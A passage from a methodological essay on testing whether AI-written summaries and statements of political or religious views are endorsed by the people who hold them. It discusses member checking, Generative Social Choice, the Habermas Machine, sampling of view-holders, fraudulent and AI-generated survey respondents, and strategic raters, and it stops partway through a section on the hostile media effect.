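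The main criticism of member checking is that people may agree out of politeness or deference. Birt and colleagues cite a worry that patients accept a researcher's account as they accept a doctor's choice of treatment, and they note that disagreeing is harder with the researcher in the room. Silence is also hard to interpret. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a study of why people in healthcare do or don't speak up, the researchers returned summaries to all 17 participants and nobody asked for a change, but the researchers sensibly didn't treat this as agreement.

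Participants may also revise what they said. Someone who reads her words months later might delete a remark that embarrasses her, or rewrite it because she has changed her mind. Her correction then shows what she would like to have said, so the researcher's original account may still have been accurate.

A further problem is that participants are poorly placed to judge findings that combine and anonymise many people's answers, as *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* points out. A melanoma patient knows why she waited to see a doctor, but not why the other 62 did. The melanoma summary included a question about whether people sometimes think a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor. One patient answered "not in my case", which is compatible with the finding.

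People do disagree when the task makes disagreeing easy. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, took findings about hardship and illegal activity back to 88 people in and around a Vietnamese national park. They showed villagers pictures of the hardships, ranked by how often earlier interviewees had mentioned them, and the villagers changed the order. The researchers attribute this to the pictures, their repeated visits and the Vietnamese assistants who led the sessions. But more than half of the 88 hadn't taken part before, so many were correcting an account of their community rather than of what they had said themselves. This suggests that a test of a model's summary should give people something to reorder or choose between, because asking "is this right?" encourages them to say yes.

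### Rating a summary of other people's opinions

Language models can summarise hundreds of comments at once, too many for a researcher to discuss with each contributor. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested such summaries on ten questions, including tariffs, refugees, tipping and the rise of internet influencers. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries, each covering a batch of 10, 20, 30 or more of these opinions.

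The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, 450 per question, with six people to each summary. Each person wrote an opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Representativeness:** how far it reflects the rater's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it provides.
- **Neutrality:** whether it presents the issue in a balanced way.
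- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

Separating the first question from the last is useful because someone may accept a summary as a basis for policy even if it barely includes her view.

These raters hadn't written the opinions in the summary, so this wasn't quite member checking. If 5 percent of people hold a certain view, about 60 percent of random batches of ten opinions won't include it. A rater with that view could rightly say that the summary doesn't reflect her perspective, even if it accurately summarises the ten opinions.

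The study's findings on minority views came from a small judge model trained on these ratings, not directly from people. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a minority. Separately, they used software to identify opinions with unusual content. The judge model scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

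| Who counted as a minority | Question | How much lower the minority scored |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they differed from most | Tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| People who said they differed from most | AI | about 0.02 |
| Writers of unusual opinions | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Writers of unusual opinions | AI | 0.04 |
| Writers of unusual opinions | All ten | 0.036 |
| A random group, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 |

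The gap across all ten questions is 34 times as large as the gap for random groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ratio is a poor guide to how badly the summaries represented people, which is easier to judge with the gaps converted back to the five-point scale. The researchers had turned each rating $r$ into a score of $(r+1)/8$ to make room for ratings from a second task, in which people compared two summaries. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the original scale, which is small, but a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points, more than half the distance between adjacent ratings.

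It is less clear who the minorities were. The two methods of identifying them overlapped by under 10 percent. One person who felt in the minority had written only that more data was needed on tariffs, which plenty of others also thought. Another person argued that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and didn't consider this unusual. Neither method defined the minority as the less popular side of the tariff question. The software looked for unusual opinions within each side, so its result is mainly evidence that summaries leave out unusual reasons, such as the churchgoer's reasons for opposing abortion.

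Even a perfectly fair summary would also leave some gap. If 20 people out of 1,000 hold a view, it may deserve only a clause, and each of the 20 will see less of their own opinion in the text than someone whose view fills a paragraph. Comparing the model's summary with a careful person's summary of the same opinions would show how much of the gap a model could avoid.

### Five statements for a hundred people

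In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method that avoids using a single text to represent everyone. A model writes a small set of statements, each giving a whole viewpoint, and every person is matched with one of them. A later version of the paper reports a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents in August 2024.

Each participant answered open questions about abortion, summed up his or her position in three sentences and rated five sample statements. GPT-4o then did two jobs. It wrote new statements for groups of people with similar views, and it predicted how well each statement would capture each person's view. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method works as follows:

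1. Write a batch of candidate statements and predict everyone's rating of each.
2. Choose the candidate with the highest 20th-best rating, so that at least 20 people should like it.
3. Match it with the 20 people who should like it best, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Let $n$ be the number of people and $k$ the number of statements. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well a statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view, and $\omega(i)$ the statement matched with that person. The guarantee amounts to saying that for every possible statement $\alpha$ and every rating level $\theta$,

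$$\left|\{\, i : u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \,\}\right| < \frac{n}{k}$$

With 100 people and five statements, this means no group of 20 people would all rate the same other statement 5 or higher while rating their own matched statements below 5.

Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more. At the start of the first round in which the method sets one of them aside, all 20 are still available, so the method could choose that statement, which has at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The statement it does choose must therefore also have at least 20 such ratings. Everyone set aside in that round, including the member of the group, then rates the chosen statement at 5 or more.

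The guarantee is weaker than "proportional representation" may suggest. A group of 19 people out of 100 can still go without a statement that they would all have loved, and protecting smaller groups requires more statements. The guarantee also assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. When checked on the sample statements, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

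The researchers recruited another 100 Americans to rate ten statements, five from the method and five that GPT-4o had written when simply given all the original answers and asked for a representative set. For each statement, participants answered "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The researchers then matched 20 people with each statement in a set so that the average rating was as high as possible.

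| Rating of the matched statement | The method's five | GPT-4o's simple request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Worse than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Eighty-four percent of people said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The matching came after the ratings, so nobody knew which statement would be theirs. Each person had five chances to find a good fit, limited only by the rule of 20 people per statement. The average of all the ratings was 2.74, below "well". The 84 percent is good evidence that the set as a whole served most people, but it isn't the endorsement rate of any one statement.

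The simple request reached 78 percent, so most of the success probably came from offering several statements by a capable writer. The more elaborate method left fewer people with a grievance, though. The largest group it failed was five people who gave top marks to a statement from the other set and lower marks to their matched statement. The statement they preferred called for criminalising abortion in all cases. The method had produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against abortion and one in between. Five people are too few to break the guarantee, but a test of holders' endorsement ought to detect a faction like this.

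The survey had no member baseline, since it included no statements by people. Fish and colleagues found that participants would prefer a model's statement to a random participant's about 75 percent of the time, but GPT-4o predicted those preferences, and the random participant might hold the opposite view. For serious uses, they suggest a better check, in which participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the model's set, and the organisers would adopt the set only if none of the participants' statements revealed a breach of the guarantee. The same votes could supply a member baseline.

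### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, instead looks for a single statement that a whole group will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they reason together under ideal conditions (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

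In the experiments, groups of about five British adults considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model turned the opinions into many candidate statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes to choose which candidates to show the group. The members then ranked those candidates themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members ranked these too. When members chose between the first winner and the revised winner, they picked the revised one 64 to 68 percent of the time.

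To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

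To see how minorities fared, the researchers used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They then treated the group statement's position $g$ as a weighted average of the minority's position $m$ and the majority's position $M$:

$$g = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their weight $w$ in the first statements was also 0.29. This weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 1, the statements moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

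Minorities fared better here than in the study of large summaries, plausibly because participants could critique the draft. One or two dissenters in a group of five can each object to it, whereas none of the 1,000 contributors to a large summary can, and an unusual opinion is easily lost among so many.

However, a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons, because a lukewarm statement lands near the middle even if it gives neither side's case. Ratings from 155 outside raters showed no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The raters did think the machine captured the majority's view better. Members' opinions also shifted towards the majority on average, so some of the final approval may have come from people who had changed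 their minds.

### Agreeing with a common statement

Members of these groups rated their endorsement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" That is a reasonable question to ask about common ground, but people can agree with a shared statement that doesn't express their own view. For example, if three members want to lower the voting age and two don't, the machine might write that young people deserve a voice and that schools should teach more about politics. All five may agree with that statement, even though it doesn't give anyone's view on the voting age.

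Tessler and colleagues recognise that members may endorse a statement because it reflects a fair process rather than because it matches their view. A member who lost the argument might accept the text as an honest record of where the group ended up, much as the oil industry's delegate in Texas could sign a briefing document he would never have written. Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that summarising, at the limit, is a way of making a decision, because it turns many inputs into one output. A member can approve of that decision without recognising their own opinion in it.

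A common statement about lowering the voting age succeeds if both supporters and opponents agree with it. But when both agree with a text meant to state the supporters' view, that text probably leaves something out.

A group statement sometimes becomes a member's own view. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their original opinion did. This resembles Dennett's standard, under which a person wishes she had put it that way. But their preference could reflect either a change of mind or better prose. In 30 percent of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's, and they wrote their original opinion, a paragraph, in five minutes.

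### How vagueness wins approval

A system that learns to win agreement may learn to say less. Consider a statement that makes $m$ separate claims, each of which 90 percent of holders accept, and assume for simplicity that their objections are independent. The share who accept every claim is

$$0.9^m$$

If a holder has a 90 percent chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all of them is 59 percent for five claims and 35 percent for ten. If holders reject any text that contains a claim they dispute, a writer gets the highest endorsement rate by making only one claim. Real holders are more forgiving, and some will mark a text down for leaving things out, but an error is usually easier to notice than an omission.

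An election among statements can have the same effect. Here is an invented group of five with three candidates:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower the voting age | Study the question further | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Study the question further | Lower the voting age |
| One | Study the question further | Lower the voting age | Keep it at 18 |

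Only one of the five people ranks further study first, but it beats each of the other options by three votes to two. It therefore wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses. This may be a good way to settle a dispute, but the winning option is an inaccurate account of what four of the five people think.

In small groups, the risk of empty statements winning endorsement seems to have been limited. Outside raters judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which they presumably wouldn't have done if the machine's statements had been empty. The risk may be greater in larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from very many people "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance".

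Fish and colleagues met the problem in early trials, when GPT-4o sometimes took no position and wrote that abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic. They added a filter for such statements, though in the main pilot it found none. Their instructions still told the model to avoid anything that a member of the group fundamentally disagreed with, which encourages omissions. Two other choices push the opposite way. They asked how well a statement captures a person's viewpoint, which gives raters a reason to mark down a thin one. They also designed their guarantee to favour specific statements, as an example from the paper shows. Two people need two statements, and rate the options like this:

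| | Ann's exact view | Ben's exact view | Vague statement 1 | Vague statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Some older voting rules add up each person's ratings of the chosen statements. Under those rules the two vague statements win, because each person's ratings of them add up to 4, compared with 3 for the two exact ones. The new guarantee counts only each person's rating of the one statement matched with them, so it requires the exact ones.

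### Asking outsiders to guess

A direct test for vagueness is to give the statement to people outside the group and see what they can work out from it. Tessler's outside raters said how informative a statement seemed, but a statement can seem informative even when readers can't work out much from it.

To test a model's statement of the case against abortion, researchers could first ask a sample of opponents whether they would allow an exception for rape, whether the law should punish doctors, and whether their main reason is religious. Outsiders would then read the statement and estimate what percentage of opponents gives each answer. Percentages are better than yes or no because opponents disagree about exceptions. If 55 percent would allow one for rape, an outsider who guesses 50 percent has understood the group much better than one who guesses 5 percent.

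A second group of outsiders should make the same estimates after reading only the words "opponents of abortion", since people can guess a good deal from a label. A third group could read what a fellow opponent wrote when asked to describe the side's beliefs. The results might look like these invented ones:

| What outsiders read | Opponents who endorse it | Average error in outsiders' estimates |
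|---|---|---|
| Only the label | n/a | 25 points |
| Model's vague statement | 92% | 24 points |
| Model's specific statement | 79% | 11 points |
| Fellow opponent's statement | 80% | 14 points |

The vague statement easily beats the member baseline on endorsement, but outsiders learn almost nothing from it that they hadn't learned from the label. The specific statement about matches the baseline on endorsement and is slightly better at informing outsiders. A pass rule could require a model to come close to the member baseline on both measures. Endorsement is still necessary because a sneering statement might also give outsiders an accurate idea of what opponents believe.

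A similar test would work for common statements. Outsiders could read the text about the voting age and guess how many of the five members wanted to lower it. They would know the answer if the text said that three members wanted the change and two opposed it, with each side's main reason, but not if it only called for further study.

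## Who counts as a holder of the view, and how to sample them

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a holder of the view. They can identify holders by a party or identity label, such as "Republican" or "Catholic", by a person's answer to one question about the issue, or by opinion clusters, as OvertonBench does. They can also turn to recognised authorities, such as clergy or party officials. These methods select different people, so the choice of method can change whether a statement is endorsed.

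### The same statement before different groups

Suppose a model's statement of the case against abortion is that life begins at conception and that the law should forbid abortion unless the mother's life is in danger. In a town of 1,000 adults, 100 hold this strict position, and 90 percent of them endorse the statement. Another 260 want abortion to be illegal in most cases but would allow it after rape, and 45 percent of them endorse the statement. The other 640 want abortion to be legal in most cases, and none of them endorse the statement. The town has 400 Republicans, of whom 80 are strict opponents, 180 would allow the exception and 140 want abortion to be legal. It also has ten leaders of churches and campaign groups that oppose abortion. The statement passes if more than half of the group asked endorse it.

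| Who counts as a holder | People | Endorse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 400 | 38% | Fail |
| Those who say abortion should be illegal in all or most cases | 360 | 58% | Pass |
| Opinion cluster of strict opponents | 100 | 90% | Pass |
| Opinion cluster that would allow the exception | 260 | 45% | Fail |
| Leaders of churches and campaign groups | 10 | 90% | Pass |

The party label works badly here because more than a third of the Republicans don't hold the view. It would be reasonable if the user had asked what Republicans think about abortion, since those 140 people would be part of the answer. How well a party label works also depends on the issue. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the study behind the PARETO dataset, found that Americans' positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives.

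Sorting people by their answer to one question avoids this problem, but who counts as a holder of the view then depends on how the question is worded. PARETO and OvertonBench both asked whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights". PARETO made people choose one option, which produced two groups. OvertonBench found six groups, including people who wanted some regulation and also affirmed the right to bear arms. People with that view had to join one of the two sides in PARETO, and they might well reject that side's statement.

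Small changes in wording also matter. PARETO's question on student debt came from polls about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the options listed for participants don't mention an amount. Someone who would cancel $10,000 but not $100,000 could reasonably have chosen either side.

Clusters avoid forced choices, but researchers can't recruit for a cluster in advance because they discover it only after people have voted. Clusters also have no names, so somebody has to put a cluster's view into words before asking a model to state it, and the members may not accept that description.

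### Leaders and ordinary supporters

Party leaders and their voters can hold very different views. In 1960, the political scientist Herbert McClosky and two colleagues published a comparison of about 3,000 delegates to the American party conventions with about 1,500 ordinary voters. The two parties' delegates differed significantly on 23 of 24 issues, but their voters differed on only seven. Republican voters were closer to the Democratic delegates than to the Republican ones. American parties have changed a lot since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to the gap today.

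Religious groups have similar gaps, even over central doctrines such as what happens to the bread and wine at Mass. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of American Catholics, 69 percent said the bread and wine are symbols, and 31 percent gave the Church's answer, that they actually become Christ's body and blood. Among those who attended Mass every week, about six in ten gave the Church's answer. Later surveys with different wording found more believers, so some of the 69 percent may have misunderstood the question. Still, a sample of self-described Catholics might endorse a sentence that priests and most weekly churchgoers would reject.

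The right judges depend on what the user asked the model. If the user asked what the Catholic Church teaches, priests and theologians should judge the answer, because the doctrine doesn't change when most Catholics misreport it. If the user asked what American Catholics believe, a good answer would mention that many of them disagree with the teaching, and a bishop who removed that would make the answer worse.

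Political movements rarely have an authority who can define the view for everyone who holds it. The head of an anti-abortion campaign group can speak for the group's policy, but many opponents of abortion belong to no group and never chose her to represent them. Her endorsement of a model's statement is evidence that they would endorse it only if researchers also know how often leaders and supporters agree.

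### How few people speak for a small group

Even a large survey may include only a few people who hold a given view. OvertonBench had about 60 raters per question. On gun control, about 36 of them (61 percent) wanted stricter laws, and three (5 percent) held the mixed view.

The standard error shows how far a sample's average is likely to be from the average of everyone who holds the view. If ratings have a standard deviation $s$ and $n$ people give one, the standard error is

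$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the average is 0.20 for the 36 people who wanted stricter laws and 0.69 for the three with the mixed view. If the true average for a view is 3.5, below the 4 that OvertonBench requires for coverage, the sample average would still reach 4 about a quarter of the time with three raters, but less than 1% of the time with 36.

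Some clusters were even smaller, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues included settings that allowed a cluster of one. On whether to fire government workers, the method sorted about 59 people into 19 clusters. DeepSeek V3 covered four of them, which together had about 38 members. The other 15 clusters shared 21 people, so at least nine must have had a single member. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a coverage of 0.25 by satisfying one cluster out of four, which contained one person. Tiny clusters were not rare on the question about government workers, though they may be rare across all 60 questions, as the paper says.

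To get a standard error of 0.20 for a view held by 5 percent of people, researchers would need 36 holders, and therefore 720 raters, per question. With 60 questions and three answers per person, they would have to recruit 14,400 people. They could instead keep the 1,200 people and ask only five questions. For testing endorsement, five questions with usable results for small groups are probably better than 60 without them.

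PARETO had more participants but also many more texts, so each response got only nine or ten ratings from each side if the sides were equal in size. A standard deviation of 1.2 on a five-point scale is 0.3 on PARETO's scale from 0 to 1, so one side's average for one response has a standard error of about 0.10. The study mostly reports averages over the ten responses of each type on an issue. Each of these averages uses about 186 ratings, 93 from each side, which lowers each side's standard error to about 0.03.

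These averages are accurate enough to detect large differences on one issue but not small ones. Average approval dropped by 0.06 from own-side text to balanced text, while the standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 0.04. A drop of 0.06 on a single issue could easily be chance, though it is well established across all 20 issues. If secular people make up a fifth of the opponents of abortion, they would have contributed about 19 ratings of the balanced answers, spread over ten texts, which is too few to tell whether a particular text was fair to them.

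### People who falsely claim the view

Some of the people recruited as holders don't hold the view. They may have clicked at random, misread the question or guessed that a certain answer would qualify them for a paid survey. Let $p$ be the share of people who hold the view and $f$ the share of everyone else who falsely claim to. If all real holders say so, the share of recruited "holders" who are false is

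$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 5 percent hold a view and 2 percent of the rest claim to. Out of 1,000 people, 50 are real holders and 19 are false ones, so about 28 percent of the recruits don't belong in the sample. The problem is much smaller for common views:

| False claims among non-holders | View held by 5% | View held by 20% | View held by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
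| 2% | 28% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 66% | 29% | 13% |

False holders can make a bad statement look acceptable. Suppose only 30 percent of real holders endorse a sneering statement, but false holders endorse every statement. If 28 percent of the sample are false holders, the overall endorsement rate rises to about 50 percent.

People who don't hold the view can distort the results even with a member baseline, because they may rate the model's statements and members' statements alike, which shrinks the difference between them. With the same share of false holders, a true shortfall of 0.35 points would appear as 0.25, so a model that should fail with a margin of 0.3 could pass.

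Two percent is a low estimate of the share of bogus respondents in some survey panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from an opt-in source, where people sign themselves up to take surveys for small rewards. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of four such trap questions.

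Insincere respondents also falsely claim to belong to groups. People who said they were Hispanic were 22 points more likely than white respondents to fail a trap question. Mercer thinks insincere respondents often claim to be Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit Hispanic people or because the question is yes-or-no. He doesn't attribute the gap to carelessness among Hispanic people. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you oppose abortion?" could also get a yes from insincere respondents who don't hold the view.

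Party labels have a similar weakness. Respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions reported voting for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris in 2024 by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, such respondents favoured Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many name the winner. A sample of a candidate's self-described supporters may therefore include more people who don't actually support the candidate if that candidate won than if they lost.

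The order of the options can also change who counts as a holder. The option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was chosen by 43 percent of respondents when it came first and 34 percent when it came second. Randomising the order, which is standard practice, prevents careless respondents from all being counted on one side, but both sides will still include some of them.

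Opt-in polls are least reliable for finding people who hold extreme views. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. In a Pew survey that used random sampling, 3 percent of young Americans agreed with a statement denying the Holocaust. If 3 percent is right, more than four in five of the apparent deniers in the opt-in poll weren't deniers, and their ratings would be poor evidence of whether real deniers endorse a model's statement of their view.

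Random sampling is the best protection against this kind of fraud, because people can't sign themselves up. Mercer says randomly sampled panels are generally immune to it. OvertonBench and PARETO used Prolific, an opt-in platform, but Pew's sample came from elsewhere, so Pew's 18 percent figure doesn't directly apply to them.

### Answers written by AI

An AI respondent can claim to hold any view and defend it well. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one from OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the program received an invented age, income, education and home state, and it remembered its earlier answers. It typed at a human pace, made plausible typos and passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks.

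Asking about doctrine wouldn't expose an AI posing as a respondent. Westwood's AI correctly identified about 75 percent of American state capitals, but only 30 percent when it was playing someone who hadn't finished high school. A quiz on Catholic teaching might therefore admit AI respondents while excluding many genuine Catholics.

How common these programs are depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with AI-detection tests to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven platforms. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five most effective tests as possible AI. The failure rate was 2.4 percent in person, 6 percent on Prolific, about 20 percent on Qualtrics's panel and 41 percent on the version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk that they tested. The difference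 between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Some online failures may have come from people who pasted in text.

A study funded by Prolific found less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of those from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool. The studies found different levels of AI use, but each found the most on Mechanical Turk, so a researcher's choice of platform matters a great deal.

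Zhang and colleagues found that an agent could evade their tests if its designer knew exactly what they were. Running the agent cost $6.23 per survey, while a participant earned $1. That would deter someone who wanted the payment, but someone who wanted to change the result might still use the agent.

Real people who get help from AI are a separate problem from fake respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, criticise Westwood for treating the two as one problem, though one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. A real opponent of abortion who has a chatbot write her statement still holds the view, and her ratings may be sincere, but her statement is no longer a good example of how members put their case. If many members do this, comparing a model's statement with the member baseline is partly a comparison of one model's writing with another's.

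Survey participants may often use AI to write their answers. Westwood cites a survey in which 34 percent of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45 percent of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may only have been moving their own words around. Researchers who need statements written by members as a baseline could collect them in person, or use ones written before chatbots became popular.

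### Remedies and what they cost

People have less reason to lie if they don't know which answer will qualify them for a study. Researchers can ask about abortion in a general survey that pays everyone the same, then invite those who say they oppose it to a second survey some weeks later and ask again. Suppose 5 percent of the first group hold the view, 2 percent of the rest falsely claim to, and 90 percent of the real holders but only 25 percent of the false ones repeat their answer in the second survey. The share of false holders falls from 28 percent to just under 10 percent. But to get 100 real holders, the researchers would have to start with about 2,200 people. They would also lose holders whose opinions waver, who may judge a statement differently from firm believers.

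Trap questions are a cheaper way to screen out bogus respondents. In Pew's survey, removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7 percent to 1 percent, and the effect of order on the immigration question from 9 points to 4. A commercial screening service worked about as well but would have rejected nearly half of the respondents, and Pew couldn't tell how many of those were genuine.

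Pew's attempt to check respondents' identities backfired. It asked for their names and addresses, looked for them in a national voter file and kept only the 36 percent it could match. The share who said yes to nearly everything rose to 12 percent. Genuine respondents were often unwilling to give their details, while many bogus ones gave details that matched, possibly someone else's. Asking for proof of church membership could similarly drive away genuine believers.

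Recruiting through churches, parties and campaign groups gives better evidence of membership, but it brings in the most committed people and misses those who hold the view but belong to no such group, such as many secular opponents of abortion. If an organisation picks the participants, it may pick good spokespeople, so researchers should draw names at random from its full membership list if it will let them.

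Quotas can keep one faction from dominating the sample. Researchers might recruit fixed numbers of religious and secular opponents, and of opponents who would and wouldn't allow exceptions. PARETO set quotas by political ideology but not by faction within each side of an issue. To set the right quotas, researchers need to know each faction's size, but for many views nobody has good figures.

If a sample comes out lopsided, researchers can weight it afterwards. Suppose 30 percent of opponents are secular but only 10 of the 100 people in the sample are. Each secular rating then gets a weight of 3 and each religious rating a weight of about 0.78. The standard formula for the effective sample size is

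$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 100 ratings here are only about as informative as 69 from a balanced sample. Much of the result also depends on ten people, and if one of them is a bot, its rating counts three times.

A multilevel model helps with small groups by borrowing information from the others. It moves each group's average towards the overall average, and moves small groups further. In a simple version, the weight on a group's own average is

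$$\frac{n}{n + s^2/t^2}$$

where $t$ is the standard deviation of the true averages across groups. With $s = 1.2$ and $t = 0.5$, a group of 36 gets a weight of 0.86 on its own ratings and a group of three gets 0.34. If the overall average is 3.2 and both groups give a statement 4.3, the estimates are about 4.15 for the large group and 3.6 for the small one. Only the large group would still pass a threshold of 4.

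Adjusting each faction's rating towards the others usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the failure that a test of endorsement is meant to find. If the model has badly misdescribed one small faction's view and satisfied everyone else, the adjustment will raise that faction's low rating. Researchers should publish the raw ratings and the number of raters alongside the adjusted figures.

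Results should also show how ratings differ within the group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer an option. A model that predicts the reverse is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right. In the same way, an endorsement rate for all opponents of abortion can hide opposite verdicts from religious and secular people. Wu and Bodhwani add that finer groups help only where there are enough data to support them, which is a good reason to choose the factions before recruiting.

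### Views that survey panels can't reach

Some groups are rare on one panel and easy to find elsewhere. A survey of 1,200 Americans would probably include one Jain or none, but India has more than four million Jains. Researchers could recruit there, provided they report that the verdict comes from Indian Jains, who may not represent Jains in America.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that an AI answer should include a position when enough people hold it, following the rule of proportional representation that Fish and colleagues used. This rule would usually leave out very small groups, such as Jains in America, which is a sensible way to keep an answer short when the user hasn't asked for a particular group's view. But the model's statement of the Jain view should still be tested, because users may ask for it and the model could get it wrong.

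Other people are on the panels but don't take part. PARETO filled its quotas of liberals and moderates within a few days, then raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. Higher pay can bring in people who are busy or mildly reluctant, but it probably won't persuade those who think AI companies or universities are hostile to their beliefs. They may also be the most likely to find the model's statement unfair.

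Researchers can show how much refusals might affect the result. Suppose they invite 100 randomly chosen members of a church, 60 take part, and 48 of those (80 percent) endorse the statement. If all 40 who refused would have rejected the statement, the rate among all 100 would be 48 percent. If all 40 would have endorsed it, the rate would be 88 percent. Short interviews with a few of those who refused could narrow that range, even if the interviews cover only their reasons for refusing.

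An online panel will not reach the strictest Amish communities, which avoid the internet. A researcher might visit them with a printed statement, though members may be reluctant to contradict a guest or to speak for their church. People who have left the community are easier to find and know it well, but they no longer hold the view and may have left because they rejected it. If nobody who holds a view will judge the statement, the researcher should report the endorsement rate as unknown.

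## Raters who answer strategically or out of loyalty

Even people who hold a view may give ratings that don't show whether a statement of it is fair. Suppose an opponent of abortion gives the model's statement of her position a 1 out of 5. She may think it deserves a 4 but hope that a bad score will push the developer to change the model, which makes her a *strategic rater*. Or she may give the 1 only to show whose side she is on, because she sees AI companies as enemies of her cause. This is *expressive rating*. Or she may sincerely find the statement hostile, because one weak sentence stood out among four fair ones.

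The remedy depends on why the rater answered as she did. A strategic rater has no reason to lie if lying can't move the result her way. A rater who answers out of loyalty may answer the actual question once she has another way to show that loyalty. But a rater who really finds the statement hostile has answered honestly, and researchers who discarded her rating would be replacing her judgment with their own.

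### Partisans watching the same news

The best-known evidence of sincere but biased perception comes from a study of news coverage of a massacre. In September 1982, soon after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps there. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television coverage. Sixty-eight were generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed in their feelings. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

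| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
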